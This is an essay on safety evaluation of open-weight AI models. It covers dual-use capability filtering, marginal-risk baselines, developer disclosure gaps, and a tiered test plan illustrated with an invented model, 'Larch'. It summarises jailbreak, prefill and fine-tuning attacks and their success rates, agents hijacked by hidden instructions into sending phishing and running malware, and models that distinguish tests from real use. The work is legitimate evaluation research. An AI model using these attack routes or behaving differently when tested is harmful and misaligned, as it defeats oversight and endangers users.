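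Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding vulnerabilities as its training grew, and attributed this to security material in the training. For the open-weight version, it removed this material from the training text and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. On an internal test using recently discovered flaws in widely used software, the released version solved 81.0% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar build without the filtering.

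The filter therefore lowered the score by about a tenth, doubling the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19.0%. The released version still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3% on the same test according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. General training in coding seems to have carried over to hacking.

The timing of the filter probably also mattered. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Filtering the later training can't remove what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. The two scores also compare the builds as Moonshot made them, and don't measure how much ability an attacker could recover by training the released weights on security material.

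AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) noted in October that nobody had independently verified the results, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights came out. Moonshot posted the weights on 4 November. Outsiders can now test the released version, but they cannot check the 9.5-point difference because Moonshot has not published the unfiltered build. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported a month later that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured 67.2% on a coding benchmark where Moonshot claimed 65.7%, which supports the company's general numbers. No outside cyber test seems to have been reported in that month, although someone may have run one without publicizing it.

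The most relevant outside evidence is about Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks as of June 2026, scored 24%. TechInformed reports that on 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. Its safeguards also did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3.1 Pro improved so much on Moonshot's own test that these results are weak evidence of what it can do. Repeating ExploitBench on its released weights would be a useful check.

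### Marginal risk

Even a model with dangerous abilities may add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge open models by their *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and sources:

Marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss concerns marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a company can do so little once the weights are out. The argument is that a person who wants help with a dangerous biology task can already download DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. If gpt-oss is only slightly better at that task, withholding it would prevent very little harm and would deprive researchers and application builders of a useful model.

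This is a sensible way to think about a single decision, but it depends on choosing the right baseline. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a hosted model by using jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Some attackers could get that much, but others would trip a filter or lose their accounts. For them the baseline is lower, and an open-weight model of equal ability adds more. The tests of Kimi K3 raise the same issue, because the testers switched off safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes hosted models with their safeguards off, Moonshot could meet this aim and still release a model that gives many people abilities they could not get before.

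### A baseline that keeps rising

The more serious weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Moonshot's test shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and kv.by also gives a score for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Difference for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% | +47.7 points |
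| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | −4.7 points |

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored no higher than DeepSeek's model, so its release did not raise the best score that open weights could reach. It did score far higher than Moonshot's own model from three months earlier. These are one company's figures on one test. The training data of newer models may have included descriptions of some of the flaws, but that seems unlikely to account for such a large rise.

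Small increases can also fall within a test's margin of error. Suppose that a test can't distinguish scores less than four points apart, and that each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last. Every developer could report in good faith that its model's score was within the margin of error of the best one already available. After ten releases, the best score would have risen by 30 points without anyone having reported an increase. Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases doesn't gradually bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

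A defender of marginal risk can reply that a developer controls only its own releases. If DeepSeek's model is already on thousands of computers, Moonshot can't make anyone safer by holding back a weaker one. That is largely right for Moonshot's decision, though a second model can still add some risk if it is easier to run or makes fewer mistakes. But the argument leaves regulators and the public no point at which to object, because each developer can cite the one before. An absolute limit avoids this problem, as does a comparison with the best open-weight model of a fixed date. OpenAI's first question about gpt-oss applied an absolute limit. Release rules that refer only to competitors have no such limit. EconoTimes mentions a document, attributed to DeepSeek, that sorts planned releases into three tiers by comparing them with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading systems worldwide.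 If the tiers use only these comparisons, the limits will rise as other models improve.

How quickly the baseline rises depends partly on how closely open-weight models follow hosted ones. The UK AI Security Institute has put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Other measures give different results. EconoTimes reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American hosted model within 93 days on one index. On Artificial Analysis's index, kv.by put K3.1 Pro three points behind the leader in October, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes gave a gap of 11 to 12 points in December and did not explain the difference. General indexes may understate the gap for particular skills,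 since Kimi K3 was well behind the American models at building working attacks.

The institute's estimate is the most useful of these for planning because it gives defenders a rough deadline. If a hosted model shows a dangerous new ability in January, defenders should expect an open-weight model with a similar ability between May and August, and should fix what they can before then.

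## Which settings developers test and report

Readers can't tell how broadly a safety claim applies unless they know which settings the developer tested. Developers publish their results in model cards, which come with the model, or in longer technical reports. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek give the settings they used for at least some of their capability scores, but say little about those they used for their refusal scores.

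Google's results are in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek's are in a safety report within *DeepSeek-R1*, and the *Nature* version of that paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, summarizes them. For other developers, the table relies on two outside reviews from 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten popular model families, and Dombrowski and colleagues looked at what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed.

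Both reviews predate Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral's Large 4. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that both companies present finance as a main use for these models. Banks will presumably want to know how the developers tested them.

In the table, "not stated" means the developer's account of its safety results doesn't answer the question. "None found" means a reviewer found no such test. "Not checked" means neither review covered the point, so the developer may have reported it.

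| Model and document | Template, system prompt and decoding in refusal tests | Prefill or missing template | Filters removed | Altered weights | What builders should add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | "Default performance", details not stated | Not stated | The release has no filter | Yes, for the larger model | Protections like those on OpenAI's own services, and a filter on the reasoning |
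| Gemma 4, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, in every test | Not stated | Monitoring, and settings that suit the product |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, in some tests | Not stated | A filter like DeepSeek's |
| Meta's Llama, reviewed 2025 | Not checked | None found | Not checked | None found | Not checked |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reviewed 2025 | Not checked | None found | Not checked | None found | Not checked |
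| Alibaba's Qwen3, reviewed 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None found | Not checked |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, reviewed 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None found | Not checked |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

A developer may have run a test without publishing it, so an empty cell doesn't mean the test wasn't run. Most of the documents are more than a year old, and several companies have released newer models since.

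### Settings for capability tests and for safety tests

OpenAI reports capability scores for gpt-oss at each of its three reasoning levels and states that it used the default system prompt. On one set of competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% at the low level and 95.8% at the high level. But the model card gives only one refusal score for each category of harmful request and does not state the reasoning level. OpenAI also warns builders that they need the right chat template to get the models' best capabilities, without reporting how the wrong template affects refusals.

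*DeepSeek-R1* similarly gives the temperature, top-p value and number of answers per question for its capability tests, and explains that always picking the most likely token made long answers repetitive and scores erratic. DeepSeek therefore knew that decoding settings could change a score, but its safety report doesn't give the settings. Google labels its Gemma 4 benchmark tables "thinking" or "without thinking", depending on whether the model reasoned before it answered, but doesn't label the safety results this way.

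Developers may be more careful with capability scores than with refusal tests because competitors will try to reproduce the scores. A reader relying on even a safety claim about the default settings has to assume that the developer ran its refusal tests with the settings it recommends. That is probably true in most cases. But ordinary changes to a system prompt can move refusal rates by several points, so a builder who gets a different rate can't tell whether the model or the settings caused the difference.

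### Gemma 4's "minimal" violations

Google ran all its safety tests of Gemma 4 without filters, which is the right choice for a model that people will download and run without them. It reports "minimal policy violations" for every model size, with both text and image inputs. It also reports improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and few unjustified refusals.

The passage reporting these results gives no rate. "Minimal" could mean one answer in a thousand or one in twenty, so it would be hard to contradict with an outside test. At most, the evidence supports a claim about the default settings, with an unknown limit.

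*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), an outside study, used software that repeatedly altered prompts and kept a varied collection of the ones that worked. These attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against Gemma 4, the lowest rate in the Gemma family and 21.3 percentage points below Gemma 3. This supports Google's claim of improvement, but the rate for misinformation was still 52.8%, while four other categories were at or near zero.

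The outside study searched for wordings that would get past the model, so its result doesn't conflict with Google's. It also shows why a developer should repeat the search for each new model. Prompts that the software had collected against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, so a developer that reused its old attacks would probably have underestimated how often new ones succeed.

Safety can also get worse from one generation to the next. The attack success rate rose by 14.7 points between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The researchers suspect that adding image input disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but they can't rule out other causes, such as different training data.

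### What ten developers disclosed

Casper and colleagues chose their ten model families from the organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released a general-purpose model in 2025. They took each organisation's most downloaded 2025 model as of 15 October. This method left out Meta, Moonshot and Mistral. The researchers looked for five kinds of safeguard that a user can't simply switch off.

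Six of the ten developers reported choosing or filtering training data for safety. IBM devoted a section to it for Granite 3.3. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote about a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences. Some of these accounts describe safety training late in the process rather than filtering the pretraining text.

Only OpenAI reported tests under tampering, in which someone alters the weights to make the model more harmful. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release, or methods for tracing copies after release.

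Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer didn't use a safeguard. Developers may have used some of these methods without documenting them, or skipped them because they don't yet work well. The second explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, which outside teams have repeatedly broken.

The review also records how much a developer wrote about a safeguard, not whether it worked. It credits OpenAI for a paragraph on data filtering, although OpenAI's own worst-case study suggests that the filtering achieved little. It doesn't count the companion filters that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published, because users can switch them off.

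### The gpt-oss card

OpenAI calls its document a model card "rather than a system card" because other people will build gpt-oss into many different systems and make their own safety decisions. OpenAI tells them they may need extra safeguards to match the protection on its own services.

The card reports refusal results for two sets of requests. On the older set, 96.7% to 100% of gpt-oss-120b's answers were safe, depending on the category. OpenAI says its recent models do so well on this set that it is no longer a useful test. The newer set is harder by design, with longer and more realistic conversations. On that set, 69.2% of the model's answers to requests for help with non-violent illegal activity were safe, compared with 100% in the similar category of the older set.

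OpenAI's hosted o4-mini scored 65.8% on the same hard requests, so gpt-oss-120b wasn't unusually weak. But even with identical settings, a claim that fewer than 5% of gpt-oss-120b's answers are unsafe would be true on the older test set and false on the newer one.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests in either set or name the models that graded the answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes both. The checklist came out a year after the card, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but readers need these basic details to judge how precise a score is.

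The gpt-oss model card also doesn't make clear whether the graders counted unsafe reasoning when the final answer was safe. That matters because Struppek and colleagues found that some models give harmful help in their reasoning and then refuse in the final answer. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss to keep its reasoning free of objectionable content, because models trained that way can learn to hide misbehaviour. It therefore warns builders not to show customers the reasoning without filtering or summarizing it.

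OpenAI tested altered weights only for gpt-oss-120b, and only in biology and cybersecurity. The smaller gpt-oss-20b is less capable, so its worst case is probably no worse than the larger model's. But many more people have the hardware to run and alter the smaller model.

Outside experts from METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method along with a third expert, Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. It declined to score every evaluation on the best of several attempts because it expected little extra gain, though its hacking tests did account for repeated attempts.

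For refusals, this evidence supports the default claim, assuming OpenAI used its recommended settings. The jailbreak tests cover only known jailbreaks, so they add limited support for the wording claim. OpenAI seems to claim about the same, describing the models as following its policies "by default" and as "relatively robust to known jailbreaks". Nothing in the card supports the configuration claim for refusals, and the later prefill results for gpt-oss-120b contradict any version of it that sets a useful limit.

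For dangerous abilities, the evidence supports the weight-change claim, the widest of the four, but only for one model, two subjects and the budget that OpenAI assumed. OpenAI's wording again matches the evidence, since OpenAI says that the model stayed below High "even with robust fine-tuning". A careless reader could think this means the model still refuses after fine-tuning, but OpenAI began by training the refusals away.

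### DeepSeek-R1's safety report

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1. DeepSeek has since published a detailed safety report, which gives results with and without the company's external filter. DeepSeek discloses more on this point than many developers do.

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, making 1,120 in total. A version of GPT-4o classified each answer as unsafe, safe and relevant, or a rejection of the question. On a sample, its labels matched human judgments more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak texts, and separately translated the questions into 50 languages. The table gives R1's results and its score on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests.

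| Test of R1 | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Plain questions, rejections | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Questions with a jailbreak, unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Questions with a jailbreak, rejections | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| Safety score across 50 languages (higher is safer) | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) | 35.0% | 89.3% |

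On plain questions, the filter lowered the share of answers that were both safe and relevant from 69.2% to 64.2%, because it also blocked some good answers. Under jailbreak attacks, the model nearly always gave unsafe answers without the filter and rarely did with it.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because they have no filter when people run them locally. That can't fully explain R1's results. Also without a filter, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak questions, less than half of R1's rate. Something in R1's own training probably weakened its resistance, which matters to builders choosing between the two.

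The HarmBench result looks worse than it is. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes much of the poor result to copyright failures, such as agreeing to write out song lyrics. The score also depends on whether testers include the model's reasoning. Without the filter, R1 scored 58.0% when they left its reasoning out and 35.0% when they included it. The higher score is relevant only to applications that hide the reasoning.

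DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without the filter for only one of the six public benchmarks it used, HarmBench. The filter raised R1's average across all six from 85.9% to 95.0%, and the whole increase comes from HarmBench. The averages alone are a poor guide to how much R1 depends on the filter when someone tries to get past its refusals.

For the released weights, the evidence supports a default claim with a limit of about 25% on DeepSeek's own questions, assuming recommended settings. The jailbreak test refutes the wording claim, and therefore the two wider claims, for any limit below 85.9%.

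DeepSeek's summary in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* rates the model's own safety as "moderate" and "comparable with GPT-4o", and lists jailbreak tests among the analyses behind this rating. The comparison is fair for plain questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time, but with jailbreaks GPT-4o's rate was 30.4%, about a third of R1's. OpenAI's external controls may have helped GPT-4o, because DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever protections they had in place.

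A reader of the summary could therefore conclude that R1's weights resist jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o did. The same statement warns that jailbreaks can lead R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that further fine-tuning could weaken its protections. But the warning includes no numbers, and the 85.9% appears only in the supplementary material.

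## What evaluations of released weights should assume

Official bodies in the US and Britain advise developers to test models with their safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Their advice doesn't specify how many settings testers should try, how often they should repeat a request, or how they should report the results.

### What official bodies ask for

The most detailed official advice is in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines. The institute was part of NIST, the US standards agency, and has since become CAISI. The draft covers deliberate use of a model to cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks.

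It advises developers: "Consider testing the model at different levels, such as the model without safeguards". It also asks them to consider every kind of access an attacker might have, from a hosted service to the weights, and to find the lowest level of access at which testers succeed. Once a developer releases the weights, every attacker has the highest level of access.

The draft also recommends that testers get the best performance they can from a model by changing the prompts, adding software tools or fine-tuning it. If real attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. The institute suggests a *margin of safety*, a buffer for the difference between the risk measured before release and the real risk afterwards. The buffer should be larger when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain.

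The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) makes only suggestions, many of which begin with "consider". It reports that the second draft was revised after comments from more than 70 experts, partly to help developers of open models apply the advice proportionately.

The UK AI Security Institute is firmer, calling tests of the worst a model can do after harmful fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. It also recommends *full-access audits*, in which auditors work with the weights, because querying a model can't show what it would do after someone altered it. It rates these audits and the filtering of training data as two of the most important techniques, though the ratings are its researchers' best guesses.

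Bengio and colleagues similarly say that developers of open-weight models should run the usual tests for closed models, plus tests that account for fine-tuning and the removal of protections. They also describe a disagreement over whether open-weight models should face stricter rules than hosted ones or be exempt from some, such as reporting requirements.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. That term could cover anything from rewording requests under the default settings to retraining the weights, so it doesn't by itself settle what a developer must test.

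The EU's code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security, is meant to help developers meet these duties. Bengio and colleagues describe it as non-binding and wrote in February 2026 that full enforcement would begin in the middle of that year. Its signatories promise to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. This will work less well for released weights, because a developer rarely learns what happens on other people's computers. The signatories that Bengio and colleagues name include OpenAI, Google and Mistral, but none of the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open-weight models.

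### What CAISI has tested

CAISI tests open-weight models itself, usually after their release. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's filter could not block any responses. With publicly available jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. The comparison isn't entirely even, because three of the American models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, are available only through services, whose own protections may have lowered their rates.

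The study also covered a risk to well-meaning users. An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks with tools, and an attacker can hide instructions in the material it reads. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests would not detect this problem, because the user never makes one.

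More recent assessments compare a model's abilities with those of earlier models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. These comparisons help estimate marginal risk, but they don't show how much more capable someone could make a model by altering its weights.

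CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed, partly because they let the model help develop cyberattacks. It finished the assessment on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. That was too late to affect the release, so tests like these would be more useful if developers gave the agency access beforehand.

### A test plan in four tiers

A developer can group its tests into tiers by how much the user can change. Each tier includes everything in the one before it, as with the four claims about defaults, wording, configurations and weights.

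| Tier | What testers change | Claim the tier tests | Whose use it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Default configuration | Nothing | Default claim | Ordinary users, and builders who follow the developer's advice |
| 2. Varied settings | Wording first, then template, system prompt, prefill and decoding, with any filter left on | Wording claim, and part of the configuration claim | Customers of hosts and applications that keep the filter |
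| 3. Filters off | The same, with no filter | Configuration claim | People who run the weights, and customers of hosts without a filter |
| 4. Altered weights | Everything, including the weights and tools, to get the most out of the model | Weight-change claim | People who use altered copies, and well-funded attackers |

If a developer releases a model without a filter, tiers 2 and 3 are the same test.

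Tier 1 takes little compute, since a few thousand answers are enough for a useful estimate. The developer should publish the exact template, system prompt, decoding settings and reasoning level, and say whether it tested a compressed copy. It should also publish the number of requests, the number of attempts at each and the judge that scored the answers. This is close to what NIST asks for in its draft, which is enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The developer should also report how many harmless requests the model refused, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

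Tier 2 should first test new wordings under the default settings, so that the wording claim gets its own figure. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that each of three methods for getting around the refusals worked on at least 98% of requests in every subject.

| What the tester could write | Success rate | Time to prepare |
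|---|---|---|
| The user's message only | 100% | 15 minutes |
| The user's message and the system message | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Both messages and the opening of the answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The quickest method reused a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model. Testers who tried only prefills would have taken ten times as long and missed the method that anyone with a chat window could use. All three methods also worked through DeepSeek's own service, so the problem isn't limited to people who run the weights.

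A developer should report the access and time that each successful method needed, as this study did, because those figures show who could use it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research institute FAR.AI, goes further and estimates an attacker's cost in dollars, which is easier to compare with what a criminal might spend. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading hosted models, and for two of them the testers found no reliable jailbreak that cost less than about $14,000. For released weights, the developer should also report the cost of using an altered copy, which will often be lower.

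**Tier 3** adds little testing work, because a filter doesn't change the weights. Testers can run every configuration without the filter, save the requests and answers, and then run the filter over them to get the tier 2 results. This shortcut misses attackers who adapt their requests to the filter, so testers should also spend some time attacking the model and filter together. The report should give the best single-configuration rate, the per-request rate, and the types of configuration tried.

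This tier's results also let evaluators compare open-weight and hosted models more fairly, provided the hosted models' filters are off too, as they were when CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models.

**Tier 4** takes by far the most resources. Testers remove the model's refusals, train it on the dangerous subject, give it tools and measure how well it does. The developer should report the computing power, staff time and training data used, the scores before and after, and which attackers could obtain the same resources. NIST's draft gives three non-government examples: an organized violent group with some funding, a single person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise.

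There is no standard way to run this tier. Casper and colleagues point out that even one ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in training method, number of steps and choice of data, and that the data makes a large difference. One failed attempt to make a model dangerous is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and testers should make several attempts.

### Why attempts matter

Suppose that a model gives harmful help on 1% of tries at a request, and that each try is independent. The chance of getting help at least once in *k* tries is:

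*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

The study of 50 models used 115 openings per request. For that many tries, this gives 1 − 0.99¹¹⁵, or about 69%. The table also includes a model that is ten times more reliable.

| Tries | Chance of help at least once, at 1% per try | Chance of help at least once, at 0.1% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 115 | 69% | 11% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

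A model that refuses every request in a test may still help users who ask repeatedly. If a model helps 1% of the time and a tester sends it 300 requests once each, it has about a 5% chance of refusing them all. A result of 0 out of 300 is therefore just about compatible with a model that would help with 69% of those requests if a user tried each one 115 times.

The calculation can also overstate the effect of repetition. If the 1% means that the model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the others, 115 tries at every request would still produce help with only one in a hundred. Real models seem to fall between the two cases, since the study of decoding settings by Howard and colleagues found that lapses cluster on particular requests. Testers can't work out the effect of repetition from an average, so they have to repeat the requests and count how many the model answers.

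Evaluators should also repeat the plain request as many times as they try it with changed settings, as the researchers did in the study of 50 models.

### One model from first test to release

A small company has built Larch, a 30-billion-parameter model, and wants to release it with a filter. The model and all figures here are invented. The company worries about fraud, which many people might attempt, and biological weapons, which few would attempt but which could do far more harm.

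Before testing, the company writes down its limits. For fraud, it wants to claim that Larch helps with fewer than 5% of requests under the recommended settings. For biology, it uses a test of 100 questions about laboratory problems whose solutions aren't published. Novices with a search engine score 25% and working biologists score 60%. The company's advisers set the limit at 45%, which applies even after someone has altered the weights.

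The company then collects 300 fraud requests. It counts a request as a failure if Larch gives substantive help at least once in the stated number of tries.

| Test | Tries per request | Fraud requests that got help |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: recommended settings with filter | 10 | 12 (4%) |
| Recommended settings with filter, repeated | 200 | 21 (7%) |
| Tier 2: best of 20 configurations, with filter | 10 | 33 (11%) |
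| Tier 2: any of the 20 configurations, with filter | 200 | 66 (22%) |
| Tier 3: best of 20 configurations, no filter | 10 | 264 (88%) |
| Tier 3: any of the 20 configurations, no filter | 200 | 291 (97%) |
| Tier 4: refusals removed | 1 | 297 (99%) |

With the filter on, changing the settings got help with 66 requests, compared with 21 from repetition alone, so the settings clearly matter. They matter much more without the filter. The fraud result for tier 4 adds almost nothing, and the company could have skipped that test by assuming that someone will remove the refusals.

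The first three tiers need about 117,000 answers. If each answer is 800 tokens long, two judge models read every answer, and a million tokens cost a dollar, the total is around $300. Staff time costs more, since two people each spend 25 hours checking the judges' verdicts on a sample of 500 answers.

The biology evaluation costs about $150,000, mostly for specialists' time and writing questions. The released version of Larch scores 9%, because it refuses most of the questions. Its score rises to 30% with the refusals removed, 35% with a search tool and 38% after further training on biology.

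The 38% score is below the limit, but with only 100 questions the margin of error is nearly ten points either way, so the true figure could be as high as 48%. The company pays for 300 more questions, and the trained version scores 34% on all 400, with a margin of error of about five points. The top of that range, 39%, is six points below the limit, which allows for attackers who have better methods than the company's testers.

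Larch passes the biology test. The company decides to release the weights despite the fraud results because fraudsters can already download altered models of similar ability, so Larch adds little to their options. The decision would be harder if Larch were much better at fraud than the models already available.

The company publishes the whole table and makes two claims. With the recommended settings and filter, Larch helped with 4% of the fraud requests when the testers tried each one ten times. The altered model scored 34% on the biology test on a stated budget and date. The company doesn't claim that Larch refuses to help with fraud. It tells application builders to keep the filter and shows them how much difference the filter makes.

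If the altered model had scored 50%, the company would have withheld the weights and offered Larch only as a hosted service. Retraining Larch without the biology text might have lowered the score but would have cost far more than the tests.

### Do worst-case tests overstate the harm?

A developer could object that hardly anyone will spend $150,000 training a model to do harm. Those who try may still fail, because an attack requires more than a dangerous ability. NIST's draft notes that harm often depends on a chain of tasks, with equipment and materials that a model can't supply, and that some attackers already have better tools.

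This is a good reason not to treat a tier 4 score as a forecast. The score measures what the model could contribute, and the developer still has to estimate how many people would try, what else they would need and how much the model would add. The test is still worth running, because the developer can't make that estimate without knowing what the model can do.

Worst-case tests can also understate the harm, because attackers have years to work on a released model while testers have weeks. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. The buffer that NIST recommends partly makes up for such errors, though nobody can reliably calculate how large it should be.

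### Can small developers afford them?

In the example, the first three tiers cost a few hundred dollars in computing and take one person about a week and a half. A company that can train a 30-billion-parameter model can afford that. Tier 4 is a burden for a university group or a small company, especially if it needs biology experts.

Evaluators can reduce costs by running automated tests first and more expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying, as NIST's draft recommends. The draft also notes that weak performance on one step of a dangerous task can be strong evidence that a model would fail at the whole task. For example, if a model can't answer basic questions about growing bacteria, a $150,000 study of its laboratory skills is unnecessary.

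Developers can also share tools. The evaluation toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues is public and can test altered versions of models with up to about 300 billion parameters on a single server with eight high-end processors. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can start from that company's results and test what the new training might have changed.

A government body is better placed to do anything larger, or any testing that requires secret information about weapons. CAISI already tests models that it didn't build. A developer that can't afford tier 4 and can't find anyone to run it could still justify releasing a weak model. Releasing a model near the frontier would be hard to justify, since the developer has presumably already spent millions on training it.

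### Do published methods help misusers?

If a developer published the exact text that got past its model's refusals, attackers wouldn't have to find it themselves. For hosted models, researchers usually tell the company first and wait for a repair. Waiting doesn't help with released weights, because the developer can't repair copies that other people hold. Struppek and colleagues report fixable flaws to developers and share the rest with the wider community.

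The developer can publish the full default configuration, because it is already in the download. For successful attacks, it can publish the type of setting, the number of tries, the access and time needed, and the success rate, and share the exact text only with auditors and other developers. Dombrowski and colleagues made a similar choice when they published their 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks without the answers.

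Withholding the details makes the results harder for outsiders to check, though an auditor who has seen all of them can partly make up for this. Withholding them also offers limited protection, because many methods are already public, including the one that worked best on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Can a finite test cover every configuration?

No test can cover every configuration, since a user can write any system prompt or opening. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing of weight changes "computationally prohibitive" and note that researchers don't yet know which tests they could safely skip.

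A search can still give a useful answer, and testers can judge when to stop by counting how many new requests each further configuration unlocks. Suppose that in the Larch tests without the filter, the first three configurations unlocked 280 requests and the last five unlocked only two more. The developer could reasonably stop there, as long as it reports 97% as the highest rate it found and not the highest rate possible. If the last five had unlocked 40 more, it would be too early to stop.

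For the most serious harms, the developer can assume that the model will comply with every request and measure only what it is able to do. The developer then doesn't need to search for the configuration that defeats the refusals. Testers still have to search for the tools, prompts and training that get the best performance out of the model, so the result remains uncertain. But a developer that finds little ability after a serious attempt has much stronger evidence of safety than one that tried 500 jailbreaks without success.

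This assumption would be wasteful for milder harms. Nearly every capable model can write a rude poem or an insulting letter, so evaluations should measure how often a model does so by default rather than whether it can.

### When the default tier is enough

Tier 1 is enough when a developer's claim is about the recommended settings and the model is too weak to add to any serious danger. Suppose a university releases a one-billion-parameter model that corrects spelling. The model does no better than guessing on a few automated tests of dangerous biology, which are scored so that refusals can't hide its knowledge. The university can then test only the default settings and publish the result.

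NIST's draft says that, for chemical and biological risks, detailed studies of possible attackers are mainly needed when a model might let malicious people do more than they already can. It says that comparing other models with similar ones already in use is usually enough.

The default tier is not enough if the university also announces that its model "won't help hackers". It is not enough for an application builder either, who needs the tier 2 wording tests run with their own prompt and filter.

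### Testing a hosted model again before release

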